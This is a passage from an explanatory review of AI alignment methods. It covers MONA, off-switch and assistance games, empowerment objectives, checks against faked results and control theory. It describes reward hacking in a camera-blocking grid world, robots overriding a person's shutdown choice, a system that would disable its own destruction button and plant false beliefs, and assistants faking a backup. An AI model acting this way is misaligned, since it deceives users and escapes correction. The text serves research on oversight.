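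MONA also needs a good enough overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world where a system should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, the system cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA training with a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the system still didn't cheat, but in the best run it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the system may have needed more training.

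### Uncertainty about the goal

Unlike the methods so far, which change how approval reaches the assistant, an assistance game changes the assistant's objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot take turns acting, and both do well only if the person's goal is met. Only the person knows the goal, so the robot starts with probabilities for the possible goals and revises them as it watches her. It treats her actions as evidence of what she wants rather than as a score to raise.

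*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan but isn't sure whether the plan would benefit the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case it is, she will allow the plan only when it helps, so proposing it first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if the plan might be either good or bad for her.

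The advantage of proposing the plan shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, carrying it out is worth 9.8 and proposing it is worth 9.9. If she also makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, proposing it is worth only 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring her. With these payoffs, it defers to her only if her error rate is lower than the chance that the plan would harm her. The paper uses a more complicated model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Its example of justified disobedience is a driverless car that doesn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

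A robot that is wrongly confident would make the same calculation. The game also assumes that the person can tell whether the plan is good for her. If she believes a false report, she sees nothing to correct, and if the robot takes her silence as evidence that she is satisfied, it will become more confident.

Recent assistants' confidence doesn't reliably match how often they are right. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how well models infer what a user wants from conversation. GPT-5.4 models committed to a task after one to three turns, and on shopping tasks they ended about as uncertain as they had begun. Qwen3.5 models took six to eight turns and learned much more. The largest Qwen model was both confident and right more often than any other model, but on command-line tasks it was confident and wrong 17.9% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a much smaller version.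 In the off-switch game, a robot that was confident and wrong would go ahead without asking.

Developers can make an assistant's uncertainty about the user's goals more explicit. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has an assistant list possible goals in plain words, give each a probability, and revise the list during the conversation. The assistant's behaviour then matched people's preferences better in three kinds of task, but the method needs more computing because it calls the model more often. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to deciding whether to ask a question. Its assistant relies on its own model of the user, which is realistic, but errors in that model could also make a useful question seem pointless.

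### Keeping the person's options open

An assistant might protect a person's ability to pursue many goals, so that it doesn't have to guess which one they have. Researchers call this ability empowerment and usually measure it, in bits, as how much the person's actions can determine what happens next. Someone who can reliably choose among eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ is 8.

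Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use this idea to train programming assistants. They cut human-written programs at random points and use a language model to estimate the probability of each following word. They then train the assistant on the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. If the next three words each have a probability of 0.9 and the fourth 0.2, the overall probability is 0.73 after three words and 0.15 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three words and stop. It therefore writes the routine parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer.

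Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with a strong alternative, and 78% preferred it. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems compared with ordinary training on examples. Nobody rates anything during training, so the assistant can't win approval by making bad code look good. But the method only teaches it when to stop writing, which relies on a boundary between routine text and decisions that advice about a relationship doesn't have.

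A high number of bits doesn't guarantee that a person can get what she wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites the example of an interface with shuffled keys. Four arrow keys still lead to four different squares, so the user still has 2 bits, but she no longer knows which key does what. In PCT terms, her actions affect what she perceives, but she can't use them to reduce her error. Helping one person can also leave a bystander able to reach fewer states than before, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes.

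Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that would count the shuffled keys as a loss. For each goal a person might have, they estimate her chance of reaching it, given how she behaves, mistakes included. With the setting they prefer, her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared chances. Four goals she can reach with certainty give 2 bits. If she would reach each only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

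Unlike the usual measure, this one gives an assistant a reason not to offer too many choices. If a person would find the item she wants in a list of six about 60% of the time, six is roughly the best length, because a longer list would lead to too many mistakes. When the measure covers several people, it gives extra weight to those with the least power.

Keeping options open can conflict with what someone wants. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, wants fewer options. So does someone who asks to delete an old partner's photographs for good. Deleting them ends her choice about whether to keep them, so an assistant that values her future choices has a reason to delay. Heitzig and Potham say their system would sometimes ask for confirmation. In an example where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks once. It would eventually obey, because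 a person who could never delete anything would also have fewer options.

That answers the objection for photographs but not for every case. According to Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour would be undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased their measure of people's power. Someone who had decided to live without the system would probably disagree.

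They suggest combining their approach with assistance games by giving more weight to goals a person is likely to have. An assistant could then learn that Alice really wants to be bound. But the more it relies on its beliefs about her goals, the more a mistaken belief matters, and the more the assistant could gain by changing her goals. To address dependence, they suggest making the system assume it may fail one day, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to a later paper.

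### Making results harder to fake

In the two-cost model of the backup, the assistant did much more real work when it couldn't fake anything. In the inspection game, making checks easier reduced embellishment, while heavier penalties did not. Both results suggest giving users evidence that they can check quickly and that an assistant can produce only by doing the work.

To check the backup, the woman could restore one photograph from a randomly chosen folder. If the assistant had copied only one of the ten folders, she would find out nine times out of ten, but if it had copied nine, she would find out only one time in ten. Spot checks are therefore good at catching large-scale faking but poor at catching small omissions. A separate program that counts the files on both drives would catch either, provided the assistant can't edit the count.

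The source of the evidence matters more than its length. A long list of copied files adds nothing if the assistant wrote it without looking at the drive. The woman needs evidence that would change if the files disappeared. For advice, this could be a link to the original document or a second opinion from someone who hasn't read the assistant's answer. Another assistant is less independent than it seems if its developer trained it on similar ratings. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, some participants' trust fell after they checked other sources, which shows why such checks are useful, but the study didn't test whether checking makes assistants more honest.

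Developers can also divide work into smaller steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. If the assistant reports after each folder, the woman has ten simple claims to check instead of one large one, although she also has more to read.

Using a check in training can weaken it, as happened with the apple gatherer's detector. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Uesato and colleagues suggest keeping some checks out of training and using them only to decide whether to release a model. These checks also weaken if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes.

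### Control theory for alignment

Engineers have well-tested mathematics for keeping systems stable under disturbances, and some researchers want to apply it to AI. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research relies too much on observations of particular models and too little on guarantees. He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from computer hardware up to society, and asks where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. This helps show, for example, that a filter on a model's answers can't repair a fault in its training data.

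In his worked example, training adjusts the model's weights, and a score such as the toxicity of its answers depends on those weights plus some noise. A controller sets the adjustments to keep the score near a target. The example assumes that the score is a known linear function of the weights, which isn't true of a large language model.

Control theory can show that a loop will hold a measured quantity near its target, but even with a perfect model of the system, it can't show that the measurement captures what people want. If a toxicity score read too low, the controller would fail in the same way as the heating with the faulty sensor. Perrier's example also concerns a developer controlling a model, so it leaves out the user, who has her own references.

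At least one AI product uses PCT, though only through its prompts. Dobson (2026), in *Building a deeply AI over a substrate you cannot retrain*, describes Clara, a system that includes a companion app and runs on other companies' language models. Dobson calls PCT's role "prompt-level Companion voice discipline", which means that written instructions ask the model to talk in a way that draws on the theory. He says that the software doesn't enforce this, and PCT isn't one of the seven checks that must succeed before a request reaches the model. He makes no claim about how well the system performs its tasks.

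Such instructions might still help, for example by making the companion ask what a user wants before it offers advice. But a model that talks about a person's goals isn't necessarily controlling for them. The companion also keeps whatever tendencies its underlying model acquired in training, because Dobson can't retrain that model. A fair test would be to disturb the user's progress towards her goal while leaving her mood unchanged, and see whether the companion acted to restore it.
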